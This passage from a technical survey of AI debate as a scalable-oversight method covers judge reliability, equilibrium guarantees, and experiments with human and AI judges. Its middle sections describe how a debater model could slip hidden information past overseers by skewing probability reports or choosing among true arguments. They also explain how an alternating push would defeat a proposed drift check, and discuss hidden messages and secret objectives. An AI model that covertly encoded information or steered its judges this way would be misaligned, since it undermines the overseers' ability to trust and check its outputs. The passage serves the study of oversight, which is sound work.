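Even a valid protocol needs a prover that can carry it out. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked current language models to prove true claims to fixed verifiers that do not learn. These verifiers accept a false claim with probability at most 2⁻²³, about one in eight million. The proof systems were valid, so any failure to convince the verifier was the prover's. On 40 multi-round cases, GPT-5.6 Sol convinced the verifier in 21 on average over three runs, and the smaller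 GPT-5.6 Terra in about 9. Mistakes in following the protocol or using tools contributed to 44% of Sol's failures.

### Human judges, oracles and incentives

The correspondence theorem depends on a judge that can choose its strategy to minimize its own errors. A person's way of judging is largely fixed, and fixing it turns the judge's decision node back into a chance node, so whether correct answers win again depends on that node's parameters. Similarly, *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that language models used as judges without further training may, near the limit of their competence, reject valid arguments or miss flawed ones, so neither completeness nor soundness is automatic.

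Training a judge also requires questions with known answers. Hammond and Adam-Day assume a set of labelled examples and look for a judge that generalizes from them. Debate was meant for questions that people cannot answer, and labels are hardest to obtain for those questions.

The framework does not include an oracle for human judgement or count how often the judge would have to consult one. The correspondence between valid proof systems and equilibria does not depend on how the players compute, so it should also apply to a judge with an oracle, provided that a valid proof system exists. Often no such system exists when there is a single prover and an oracle. Chen and colleagues found exceptions for robust computations. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check these computations more efficiently by returning the prover to a saved earlier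 state.

The theorems also do not identify which variables the players gain by influencing, although soundness has a consequence for one of them, the verdict. Suppose Alice earns a point whenever the judge accepts her claim, and the judge is perfectly sound. If her claim is false, the judge rejects it whatever message she sends. Replacing the verdict with the one that another message would have produced changes nothing, so she has no control incentive on the verdict. The absence of this incentive does not imply soundness, because she would also lack it if the judge accepted everything.

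In nip, a path also runs from Alice's early messages through the judge's later questions to the verdict, so the graph admits an incentive to steer the questioning. Steering cannot help her defend a false claim if the judge is perfectly sound, but it might if the judge sometimes accepts false claims. The value of ε_s limits how often she can succeed, but we cannot tell from it whether she does so by steering.

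## Correct verdicts from debaters with a second objective

Even if a debate protocol limits false verdicts, a debater arguing for a correct verdict can still influence what else the judge believes. Suppose Alice has to show that a bridge is unsafe, and any of several true arguments would be enough. She can choose the ones that also suggest the damage came from neglected maintenance, even though the debate isn't about the cause. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, use this example to introduce debaters who want something besides a win.

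### Winning often enough

Holland and colleagues give Alice a task objective and a latent objective. The task objective, Φ, is 1 if she wins and 0 if she loses, so its average is her chance of winning. The latent objective, Ψ, scores some other property of the debate. She values the outcome at Φ + λΨ, where λ ≥ 0 is the weight she puts on the latent objective.

With the strategies of Bob and the judge held fixed, a strategy σ for Alice is admissible if she wins with probability at least γ:

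Σ^γ = {σ : E[Φ(σ)] ≥ γ}.

Alice picks the strategy in this set that maximizes E[Φ + λΨ]. Her second aim can affect her choice only when more than one strategy is admissible, which is usually the case because most questions have many good arguments.

The latent objective that Holland and colleagues analyse is disclosure. Let Q be a hidden fact that Alice knows and the judge has no need to assess, X the question, and V everything the judge sees. Disclosure is the mutual information

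Ψ = I(Q; V | X) = H(Q | X) − H(Q | V, X),

where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. A yes-or-no fact with even odds has one bit of uncertainty, so a debate that settles it discloses one bit. The definition counts information that is available in V, whether or not the judge notices it.

Even a correct answer can carry such information. In one example, a program has to find any marked entry in a long list, and Q determines which half of the list contains three-quarters of the marked entries. A program that tries entries at random always returns a marked entry and takes equally long for either value of Q. But the entry comes from the half with more marked entries three times out of four, so it reveals 0.19 bits about Q if both values are equally likely. A program with access to a secret could deliberately send it by trying one half slightly more often, and its answers would all still be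 correct.

### Small pushes on many probabilities

Holland and colleagues apply the framework to the version of doubly-efficient debate for varying human answers, in which Alice states a probability at each step and a random draw with that probability determines the next entry. Alice can exploit the protocol's tolerance for small errors by estimating each probability honestly, then adding a small amount Δ if Q is true and subtracting Δ if it is false.

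If Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is the protocol's precision level, the second objective hardly affects Alice's chance of winning against an honest Bob. For K = 1, d is 150, so Δ must be below about 0.042 percentage points. If the procedure under debate outputs "yes" 90% of the time, Alice then wins between 88.7% and 91.3% of debates.

Bob may well notice what Alice is doing, because in a million-step debate he simulates about 80 million human answers per step, enough to detect a push of 0.04 points in most rounds. But the judge rules against Alice only if her probability differs from the judge's sample by about 0.17 points, so Bob would lose if he objected. This comparison follows from the protocol's constants and is not in the paper. Alice does lose debates if she makes larger pushes. Her chance of getting through even the first round falls steeply around 0.33 points, the gap at which an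 honest Bob aborts.

Disclosure, meanwhile, is at least on the order of

H(Q | X) × min{1, Δ²T}

in a debate of T rounds, provided that Q is uncertain enough to begin with and every step has a probability between 1% and 99%. This lower bound grows linearly with the number of rounds until it levels off. It also grows with the square of the push, so a push half as large needs four times as many rounds. The total can never exceed the uncertainty in Q, which is at most one bit here.

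Suppose each of a million steps is close to a coin toss and Alice pushes the probability of "yes" by 0.04 percentage points at each step. Without the pushes, the transcript would contain 500,000 "yes" entries on average, with a standard deviation of 500. The pushes move the average by 400. Someone who guesses Q by checking whether the count is above 500,000 is right about 79% of the time. With ten million steps, the same method is right more than 99% of the time.

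If Bob aborts, the judge receives Alice's exact probability, which can immediately reveal whether Q is true. Suppose she bases each estimate on 1,000 samples, so an honest report is a multiple of 0.001. With Δ = 0.0003, her reports have a 3 in the fourth decimal place if Q is true and a 7 if it is false. Rounding would remove this clue. Holland and colleagues mention less precise reports, shorter debates and restricted access to transcripts as possible remedies, but have not worked out how each would affect correctness.

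They assume that the judge sees the whole transcript. In the original protocol, a judge with no dispute to settle needs only the last entry. The Lipschitz condition limits how far the pushes can move that entry's probability, and in the example above the entry would disclose roughly a millionth of a bit. The leak therefore matters mainly when people or other systems read the full transcript, for instance in an audit.

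This Alice is not strictly honest, because she knowingly misstates every probability, though by too little to incur a penalty. In the bridge example, everything she says is true.

### Checking for drift

Holland and colleagues point out that Alice's gain from the second objective may outweigh a penalty for each report that differs from human judgement. They instead propose giving Bob another kind of challenge, in which he claims that Alice's probabilities have been biased in one direction over the last W rounds. The judge then samples human answers for all W rounds, adds up the signed differences from her reports, and rules against her if the total is at least √W/(4d) in either direction. Honest errors partly cancel, so their total typically grows only as √W, while the total from a consistent bias grows in proportion to W.

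With this check, an honest Alice still wins with probability at least 3/5 when her claim is true, whatever Bob does. If Alice pushes by 1/(d√W) or more, she wins with probability at most 1/150 against an honest Bob.

The judge has to do the extra work. To catch a push of 0.04 points when d is 150, the window must cover 278 rounds. If all those rounds involve human judgement, the paper's formula requires about 12 billion human answers, compared with about 20 million for a single disputed step. Catching a push half as large requires a window four times as long.

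Holland and colleagues claim only that the check limits the strategy they studied, not that it keeps transcripts confidential. A simple change of strategy, which the paper doesn't discuss, gets around the check. If Q is true, Alice pushes up in odd rounds and down in even ones, and if Q is false, she does the reverse. The pushes in any window then add up to at most Δ, but a reader who knows the pattern learns as much as before.

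Alice also passes the check when she chooses among true arguments. In the version of doubly-efficient debate where she first proposes a plan, she can convey ten bits by choosing one of 1,024 equally good plans, without misstating any probability.

### The extra utility node

No published causal game includes the second objective, but it is easy to add. In the models of Everitt and colleagues, an agent maximizes the sum of its utility nodes, so adding the objective only requires giving Alice another utility node.

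| Node | Kind | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden fact | chance | question |
| Alice's statements | decision | question, hidden fact, earlier statements |
| Bob's statements | decision | question, earlier statements |
| Verdict | chance | question, all statements |
| Judge's belief about the hidden fact | chance | question, all statements |
| Rewards for winning | utility, one per debater | verdict |
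| Alice's second payoff | utility | judge's belief, hidden fact |

The graph now has a path from Alice's statements through the judge's belief to her second payoff that bypasses the verdict. By the path criterion, the graph therefore admits a control incentive for Alice on the belief. Without the second payoff, no path leads from the belief to a reward, so she has no such incentive under any parameters.

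In the bridge debate, suppose rusted bolts and an overloaded deck each prove the bridge unsafe, whatever Bob replies. The judge starts 50% sure that the owner neglected maintenance, and Alice's second payoff is λ times the judge's final belief in neglect.

| Alice's argument | Chance of winning | Judge's belief in neglect | Alice's total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rusted bolts | 1 | 80% | 1 + 0.8λ |
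| Overloaded deck | 1 | 50% | 1 + 0.5λ |

Completeness is perfect in both rows. If λ is 0, Alice has no preference. For any larger λ, she cites the bolts and has a control incentive on the judge's belief, worth 0.3λ. An Alice who only wants to win might also cite the bolts, and the transcript would be the same. But in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, an agent causes an outcome intentionally only if the outcome is instrumental in achieving utility, so for her the change in the judge's belief would be a side effect.

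To represent disclosure, the second payoff can be the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the judge's final probability for the true value of Q to the initial one. If the judge knows Alice's strategy and updates correctly, the average of this payoff is the mutual information. A judge who doesn't know her code may learn nothing, even though the information is there. Holland and colleagues also suggest an objective that rewards Alice for moving the judge towards a belief of her choice.

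The completeness theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues still holds, because it concerns what an honest strategy can achieve and not what Alice wants. But it no longer implies that she wins at least 3/5 of the time in equilibrium when her claim is true, because switching to the honest strategy might now lose her the second payoff. If that payoff is worth between 0 and λ, all that follows is

P[Alice wins] ≥ 3/5 − λ.

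With λ = 0.1, Alice might win only half the time. If her claim is false, Bob can still limit her probability of winning to 2/5, and in equilibrium he will do so if he cares only about winning. So the equilibrium bound depends on Alice's motives when the claim is true and on Bob's when it is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that both debaters train to win a zero-sum game, which excludes a second payoff. Even under that assumption, the theorem constrains only the verdict.

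### Choosing at random among good answers

Pfau and Irving (2025), in *Unexploitable search*, describe the same freedom in tasks such as coding and research advice, where many answers earn a high reward. They call the unspecified choices free parameters. A system could give sound advice about which experiments to run while systematically failing to mention what the researchers have overlooked. It might be serving a secret reward function, or using its choice of answers to send hidden information.

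The proposed remedy is a zero-sum game meant to make the system choose at random among good answers. Rewarding randomness directly is not enough, because a system could vary only the variable names in its code and keep the vulnerabilities.

1. Bob secretly chooses a rule that labels some outputs "evil".
2. Alice produces an output.
3. If the rule doesn't label it evil, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce an output that scores about as well and that his rule allows.

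Suppose there are four equally good outputs. Bob's best strategy is to allow one at random and label the other three evil. Alice's is to choose each of the four with equal probability, so she wins a quarter of the time. If she always chose her favourite, Bob would allow a different one and she would never win. Pfau and Irving also assume that every harmful output has a harmless one near it with a similar score. At least half of Alice's outputs are then harmless.

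That equilibrium assumes unlimited computing power. A proposed practical version of the game limits Bob to rules that a short prompt can express. Short prompts can describe many properties relevant to safety but not an arbitrary renaming of variables, so Alice would have less irrelevant variation to learn.

A critic in the comments objects that Bob can also invert a good rule and label harmless outputs evil, which would reward Alice for being harmful about half the time. A respondent answers that harmless answers should greatly outnumber harmful ones, and that Alice would find it hard to serve the same hidden aim across many questions if she had to spread her choices. The respondent concedes that making harmful outputs very rare would require a much stronger assumption, which may not hold for backdoors in code. The critic would rather penalize outputs that a person continuing the same work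 would be unlikely to produce. The respondent says this would limit the system to human ability and require people to keep supplying examples.

Pfau and Irving's analysis of the game sets aside hidden messages, which the rules do not prevent. If Alice has two good outputs, she can choose one when Q is true and the other when it is false. If Q is equally likely to be true or false and Bob doesn't know which, her choice looks like a coin toss to him. She wins as often as she would by tossing a coin, and anyone who knows the code learns whether Q is true. To stop this, Bob would also need to know whether Q is true.

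### Training debaters who want only to win

One reply is that debate training should produce debaters whose only objective is to win. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what such an argument would need for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Training must bring the debaters close to an equilibrium in which errors are rare, and it must continue during use so that their behaviour doesn't drift. The setting must also be one where a few errors cannot cause serious harm.

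The developer also needs an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the debaters are not avoiding highly rewarded strategies to prevent training from reinforcing them. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to obtain one.

Even with all of this in place, a second objective could survive. An Alice who always cites the rusted bolts wins as often as one who chooses her argument at random, so either strategy can be part of an equilibrium. Debate training gives her no reason to acquire or abandon the second objective. In the debate diagram of Everitt and colleagues, Alice's only utility node is her reward for winning. The extra node represents a preference from some other source, such as earlier training, which that reward doesn't penalize. The reply therefore also needs evidence that Alice has no such preference, or a reward that penalizes acting on it.

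Buhl and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that a debate about whether a research paper contains untrue claims may miss claims that are true but subtly misleading. They suggest also debating the agent's individual actions, and resetting its data centre after each task so that small harms cannot build up through coordination. But copies of one system might pursue the same aim without communicating, and they expect to need further methods, including unexploitable search. Ordinary debate could penalise an important omission if the human judge could recognise it once Bob pointed it out. It is harder to deal with an omission whose importance the judge cannot see even after a good explanation.

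## What each model assumes about the judge

Whether a judge can recognise a lie or an important omission depends on how the model describes the judge. The table compares six descriptions.

| Judge | Where it appears | What makes an answer correct | What the judge has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial-time function | PSPACE theorem | an optimal debater can win with it before this judge | apply a fixed algorithm to the transcript |
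| Exact oracle | doubly-efficient debate, fixed answers | the procedure outputs it when it consults the oracle | carry out one step, with at most one human answer |
| Noisy oracle | doubly-efficient debate, varying answers | the procedure outputs it more than two-thirds of the time | estimate one probability from many independent human answers |
| Oracle consulted in the last round | prover-estimator and sensitivity debate | it follows from the oracle's answers at the leaves of the tree | answer one simple claim |
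| Learning player | neural interactive proofs | it matches a label that exists before the game | choose the strategy with the fewest errors |
| Chance node | influence diagram of debate | not specified | not specified |

### When the judge defines the right answer

In the first four rows, the judge is part of the definition of a correct answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023), for example, say that a procedure M decides a language L with oracle O, which represents human judgment, if M outputs "yes" on exactly the questions in L when it consults O. The correct answers are the ones people would reach by carrying out M in full. If O is often mistaken, the theorem still holds, but for the language that M decides using the mistaken answers. No theorem of this kind can show that the judge is wrong, because the oracle's answers are right by definition.

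Suppose clause 412 of the 1,000-clause contract is unlawful, but every expert reads it as lawful. Alice says the contract is acceptable, and Bob points to clause 412. The judge asks an expert, who accepts the clause, so Bob loses, and he would lose again each time the debate was repeated. In the theorem's terms, Alice is the honest debater and Bob is the dishonest one.

The 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate calls the same black box both the human judgement oracle and the "ground-truth oracle". The PSPACE theorem differs a little because its judge can be an algorithm for a problem with an independent definition. If the judge tests whether 15 is prime, a mathematician can check the test against the definition of a prime. When a person replaces the algorithm, there is often no such definition to check against.

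The theorems guarantee that a short debate reaches the verdict people would reach by following a much longer procedure. That procedure can include safeguards, such as a second expert's opinion on every clause, but a second opinion helps only if the two experts don't make the same mistake.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is fallible, and that developers usually train a reward model to imitate it from a limited number of examples, which adds more error. Their noisy oracle covers people who disagree at random. They leave open whether debate can work when the oracle is wrong about a limited set of questions, either arbitrary or randomly selected.

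Only the learning player has a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on the judge, since its error rates are measured by comparing its verdicts with known labels. But somebody has to supply those labels, and if an expert gets one wrong, the standard again depends on a mistaken judgment.

### A node for the truth

Everitt and colleagues point out that modellers can choose which variables a causal diagram includes, as long as the arrows represent the causal relationships correctly. The following version of the debate diagram, which is derived from the rules and has not been published, adds the truth as a variable.

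| Node | Kind | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | chance | – |
| Question | chance | – |
| True answer | chance | question, facts |
| Statements | decisions by Alice and Bob | question, earlier statements, facts the debater knows |
| Human answers | chance | question, statements, facts people know |
| Judgement | chance | question, statements, human answers |
| Error | chance | true answer, judgement |
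| Rewards | utility, one per debater | judgement |

The causal diagram has no arrow from the true answer to the judgement. The two can agree because both depend on the facts, which affect the judgement through what the debaters say and what people already know. They diverge if the debaters leave out a fact that people don't know, or if people misinterpret what they hear.

The theorems use a different graph, in which the correct answer depends on the human answers and not directly on the facts. The full error then has two parts:

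P[verdict ≠ truth] ≤ P[verdict ≠ oracle's answer] + P[oracle's answer ≠ truth],

where the oracle's answer is the result of running the whole procedure with human judgement. The theorems limit only the first term. If that term is 2% and the procedure gives the wrong answer to 10% of questions, up to 12% of verdicts are wrong. Repeating each debate can bring the first term close to zero, but the second stays at 10%.

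Under the path criterion, neither debater has a control incentive on the error, whatever the parameters, because no arrow leaves the error node. Both may have an incentive to influence the judgement, but this favours the truth only where the judgement follows the truth.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models debate as a game rather than a causal graph, and its model does include the truth. A function measures how far each possible answer is from the truth, and the "debate error" is this distance for the winning answer. The judge is part of the game's rules, and a judge who asks questions can be added as a chance player with a fixed strategy. A debate promotes truth if the debate error is zero under all optimal play.

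In the simplest version of Kovařík and Carey's model, the debaters take turns revealing features of the world, up to N each, and cannot lie. The judge updates correctly on each feature but treats the features as if nobody had selected them strategically. Kovařík and Carey prove that the debate promotes truth if the answer depends on at most N features. If it depends on N + 1, the error can be as large as possible.

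Suppose a rocket is ready only if all 11 of its valves work, each valve initially has an even chance of working, and each debater may make five statements. All 11 valves work. Alice shows that five of them work, and Bob talks only about things unrelated to the valves. The judge concludes that the chance of the other six all working, and so of the rocket being ready, is (1/2)⁶, or 1/64. The debaters' rewards depend on how close their answers are to the judge's final belief, so both do best by answering 1/64, although the correct answer is 1.

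This judge errs by ignoring what Bob's silence suggests, since Bob would have mentioned a broken valve if he knew of one. The judge is not biased against rockets or mistaken about any valve. The rules of doubly-efficient debate build in the inference from silence, because Alice's transcript stands unless Bob successfully challenges a step.

### A bias of one percentage point

Even a small bias in the judge can penalize a debater who reports the truth. In doubly-efficient debate with varying human answers and K = 1, Alice loses a disputed step if her probability differs from the judge's sample by 1/600 (about 0.17 percentage points) or more.

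In the caffeine and learning example, suppose 75% of raters would call the study clearly flawed if they read it carefully, but a confusing chart raises the figure to 76% among the raters the judge asks. Alice reports 75%. Bob has predicted 76%, and the difference exceeds the 0.33 points at which an honest Bob aborts. The percentage in the judge's sample of about 20 million answers has a standard deviation of only 0.01 points, so it comes out very close to 76%. Alice almost certainly loses, and a larger sample would make her loss even more certain.

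If Alice reports 76% instead, she wins the dispute. The protocol rewards her for predicting what the raters will say, including their mistake. A Bob who only wants to win could exploit a bias of just 0.2 points by aborting when the theorem's honest Bob would not.

The final verdict may still be right. Because K is 1, if M is right 90% of the time with careful raters, it is right at least 89% of the time with the actual raters. So if Alice copies the raters' bias, she still usually defends the right conclusion, even though she misstates the study's quality.

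The upper bound on the damage from bias grows with K. If M is right 90% of the time with careful raters, a one-percentage-point bias cannot push its accuracy below the two-thirds that the theorem requires as long as K is at most 23. The contract has K = 1,000, so if every clause is sound but raters reject each one 1% of the time, it passes only about once in 23,000 attempts.

The designer could also widen the tolerance. The theorem sets the precision level d to 150 for K = 1, but its proof still gives useful bounds with d = 12. An honest report may then be off by up to 1/96, just over one percentage point, so reporting 75% counts as accurate. Alice's guaranteed chance of winning with a true claim falls from 0.634 to 0.560, and the limit on her chance with a false claim rises from 0.4 to 0.477. The judge needs about 127,000 human answers per dispute instead of 20 million, but must repeat the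 debate more times to be confident of the verdict. Alice also has more room to hide information in her probabilities.

The proof cannot tolerate much more bias than this. If its other constants stay the same, a bias above about 1.3 points would require a d so small that the limit for false claims would reach one half. These calculations about bias are not in the paper.

### Allowing for systematic error

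Buhl and colleagues assume good human input in their safety case. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) looks for a weaker, testable assumption, namely that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, though nobody knows which ones.

The proposal gives Bob the new power to choose a classifier, which is a rule that marks some questions as rejected. Whenever the debate consults human judgement on a rejected question, Bob may replace the human's answer with any other. The classifier may reject at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, in equilibrium Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives every set of errors within that limit.

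Suppose μ gives equal weight to a million questions and ε is 0.1%, so Bob can rewrite up to 1,000 answers. If Alice's claim rests on 99 papers, 66 of which support it, Bob can defeat it by rewriting 17 answers. If she instead relies on 10,000 separate measurements, 6,200 of which support her, he would have to rewrite 1,200 answers to remove her majority, which is more than he is allowed. The protocol therefore rejects many sound arguments that rest on too few answers.

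In a comment on the post, Wei Dai extends this worry by replacing human judgement with an oracle that correctly reports whether any computer program will eventually stop. Any one program is a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob could rewrite every oracle answer relevant to it, and Alice could win only if she could work out for herself whether the program stops.

The choice of μ is just as difficult. It could be the distribution of questions that people normally face or of those that trained debaters put to the judge. Developers can observe the second distribution but may not know the first. The two may be very different, because debaters might steer towards strange questions. If people are wrong about 1% of ordinary questions and every debate ends on one of those, the judge is always wrong. The diagram has a path from the statements through the human answers to the rewards, so it admits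 an incentive for this kind of steering.

Bob's classifier would also be far too large to write down. Irving suggests instead cross-examining a copy of Bob, named Cliff, that is saved at the start of the debate. Anyone can ask Cliff whether he rejects a particular question. The judge samples questions from μ to check that Cliff does not reject too many, and Bob may rewrite an answer only if Cliff rejects the question. Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance. It is also unclear what happens when the debaters have limited computing power, because Bob could then reject only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently.

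Wei Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε on questions with no known answers. The replies suggest two approaches. Developers could compare ordinary answers with those of larger, more expert teams given more time, but this works only for some questions and requires knowing μ. Or they could raise the assumed ε until the system stops making progress on useful tasks, then lower it slightly. The second approach finds the largest error rate the system can allow for while still making progress, which may be smaller than the real one.

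### Judges who start with a false belief

Experiments on questions with known answers can directly measure the gap between judgement and truth, but the judge's prior knowledge can distort the results. *Confirmation bias a challenge for scalable oversight* (2026) reanalyses earlier work in which simple supervision methods seemed to succeed, and finds that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the AI models did not.

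Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recorded what judges believed beforehand. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. For each pair, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, with three turns per copy and at most 100 words per turn. The 507 human participants were not experts, and about half held a false general belief about their topic. In a comparison condition called consultancy, one AI argued for an assigned answer and the judge could ask it questions.

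Accuracy among people who read a debate rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. In consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not significant. The experiment tests whether argument can overcome an error the judge brings to the debate. It often did, but people who read a debate were still wrong about 42% of the time afterwards.

Repeating a debate with new judges would help only if most judges get that question right. If each judge independently had a 57.6% chance of being right on every question, a majority of 101 judges would be right 94% of the time. But if all the judges were right on the same 57.6% of questions, the majority would do no better than a single judge. In the experiment, individuals averaged 61.3% accuracy, while small groups in the same pool of data reached 62.5% by voting and 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence.

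AI judges had more mixed results. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also told some judges to start from a true or false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 judges given a false belief were right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. These judges may have been obeying the instruction rather than misunderstanding the argument.

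Panels of AI judges test the assumption that more samples of judgement bring the result closer to the truth. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven did not significantly improve the accuracy of any method. When all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, those in a correct minority switched to the majority's answer more often than those in a mistaken minority. In panels of seven that mixed models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, though the experiment could not separate the effect of mixing models from that of mixing personas. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Voudouris, Witte and Akata that systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might help.

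The debaters had not trained against these judges, so they had no chance to learn which mistakes the judges make. The results therefore show typical performance but do not test a soundness bound, which must hold even against the lie most likely to fool the judge.

### Judges who stop checking

In the theorems, the judge checks the disputed step instead of trusting a debater's claim about it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines whether AI judges do this, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all of which a computer can mark. One copy of a strong model proposed a solution, another copy agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the paper's version of consultancy, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic.

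The table shows how much higher the judge scored with debate than with consultancy. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything. The last two columns show how often, in a review of correct verdicts, the judge had worked through the problem itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, points | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
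|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two are not. A simpler prompt reduced the first gain to 7.3 points. Where debate helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, which matters in training because approving a wrong solution rewards the mistake.

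In the two pairs that gained nothing, the judges checked less after a critic spoke and treated the critic's objection as testimony to summarize. In the earlier example of 91, the judge checked the claims with a fixed probability q. These results suggest that q can depend on what the debaters say, so adding a second debater may weaken the check that the proofs rely on.

The critics in those two pairs were also no better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so the judges had little to gain by listening to them. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues cannot separate the two explanations or rule out a more general difference in ability. They recommend measuring both factors before using debate to supply rewards.

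Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals did not change the scores. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a different pattern when models train on the judge's rewards. Letting Alice answer Bob's criticism helped more when the judge was weak. Training with a deliberately weakened judge and this extra turn produced nearly the same accuracy as training with the standard judge and no extra turn.

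## From a winning honest strategy to trained debaters

Even when the judge is reliable and a winning honest strategy exists, what two trained debaters will do still depends on which strategies they can carry out and how training changes them.

### What an honest strategy fixes in equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium of doubly-efficient debate with varying human answers, neither debater can gain by switching to the honest strategy. Let V(A, B) be the probability that the judge accepts Alice's claim when she plays strategy A and Bob plays strategy B, and let A* and B* be their honest strategies. If the claim is true,

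V(A, B) ≥ V(A*, B) ≥ 3/5.

If the claim is false,

V(A, B) ≤ V(A, B*) ≤ 2/5.

The verdict is therefore correct with probability at least 3/5, so the majority verdict across 101 independent debates is wrong at most about 2% of the time.

Trained debaters will only come close to an equilibrium. If each could still gain up to α by switching strategy, the lower bound on the probability of a correct verdict falls to 3/5 − α. With α = 0.05, the majority verdict of 101 debates could be wrong up to 16% of the time, and it takes about 420 debates to bring that error rate back to 2%. With α = 0.1, the bound is one half, and repeating the debate no longer improves the guarantee.

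The two inequalities constrain the verdict but not what the debaters say. Exact honesty is not an equilibrium in this protocol, although nobody has published the argument for this. With K = 1, the judge rules against Alice in a dispute only if her stated probability is off by about 0.17 percentage points or more. Suppose the procedure is to ask one randomly chosen person, and 90% of people would say "yes". If Alice states 90.12%, she wins 90.12% of debates instead of 90%, and if Bob objects, the judge will almost certainly rule for her after sampling. Alice therefore gains a tiny amount by overstating the probability.

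The inequalities also apply to each claim separately, whereas a network's weights determine its behaviour on all questions at once. Buhl and colleagues point out that an equilibrium of training is an equilibrium between whole policies. Suppose half of all claims are true, and the only policy Alice could switch to is honesty on every claim. That policy is guaranteed to win only 3/5 of the debates about true claims, so in equilibrium she is guaranteed to win only 30% of all debates. By the same reasoning applied to Bob, she wins at most 70%. A judge who accepts 30% of true claims and 30% of false ones would satisfy both limits and be right half the time.

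The guarantee for each claim holds again if Alice can adopt a combined policy that is honest on true claims and behaves as she did before on false ones. In doubly-efficient debate she can do this with little extra computation, because she can find out whether a claim is true by running the procedure a few times.

### Strategies the debaters can run

Both inequalities compare a debater's strategy with an honest alternative, so they apply only if the debater could have adopted that alternative. Irving and colleagues observed in 2018 that limited capacity can make a game of perfect information behave like one of imperfect information. For example, if Bob can read Alice's counts for the two halves of a range but cannot work out which is wrong, he is no better off than if he couldn't see them.

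In the prime-counting debate, the honest strategy can quickly become impractical as the numbers get longer. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues knew for counting the primes of up to n bits takes about 2^(n/2) steps. That is about 4 billion steps for 64-bit numbers, which a computer can manage, but about 10³⁰ for 200-bit numbers. The PSPACE theorem covers both cases, but a real debater could use this algorithm to play the honest strategy only in the 64-bit case.

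The table compares what each protocol requires of the honest side.

| Protocol | Honest Alice must | Honest Bob must | Opponent's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited debaters | solve any problem in PSPACE | do the same | unlimited |
| Doubly-efficient | write out the whole argument | check every step | unlimited |
| Prover-estimator | find a stable decomposition and answer its subclaims | run a circuit that calls Alice's strategy many times | Bob's unlimited, Alice's limited to an agreed set of strategies |
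| Sensitivity | find a decomposition with low sensitivity and answer its subclaims | solve a linear program and draw at random | unlimited |

If Alice lacks the computing power to find a stable decomposition, the judge may reject a true claim, which makes the system less useful, but if Bob lacks the computing power to run his strategy, the judge may accept a false one. For prover-estimator debate, Buhl and colleagues require that Bob need at most a polynomial factor more computing power than Alice. They leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could construct the debaters.

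The honest strategy also has to earn noticeably more than a dishonest one, or training will not find it. Take a sensitivity debate with three levels and ρ = 4, and suppose every question has a suitable decomposition. An honest Alice wins every debate, while an Alice with a false answer may win 63 out of 64. If she answers a fraction γ of the questions wrongly, and each debater is within α of its best payoff, then

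1 − α ≤ V ≤ 1 − γ/64 + α,

so γ is at most 128α. Debaters who fall short by a tenth of a percentage point may be wrong on 13% of the questions. If they fall short by a full point, the bound rules out nothing. A developer could instead reward Alice only for winning 190 debates in a row, which a liar manages about 5% of the time. A shortfall of one point then allows about 2% wrong answers, but each reward can require 190 human answers. These figures follow from the published bounds but are not in the paper.

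Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the same difficulty for recursive debate, where a Bob who picks subclaims at random may catch a flaw only once in about q^d debates. In prover-estimator debate, an honest debater gains on the order of 1/ρ^d per debate, which is much more than in recursive debate when the argument is stable. But in the earlier example with four levels of three-way majorities, guaranteeing 95% accuracy still requires each debater to be within 0.0013 points of its best payoff.

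### Three targets for training

A dominant strategy is the easiest kind to learn through training. If Alice has one, playing it more often never lowers her payoff, whatever Bob does. A debater can therefore learn its dominant strategy before its opponent becomes competent.

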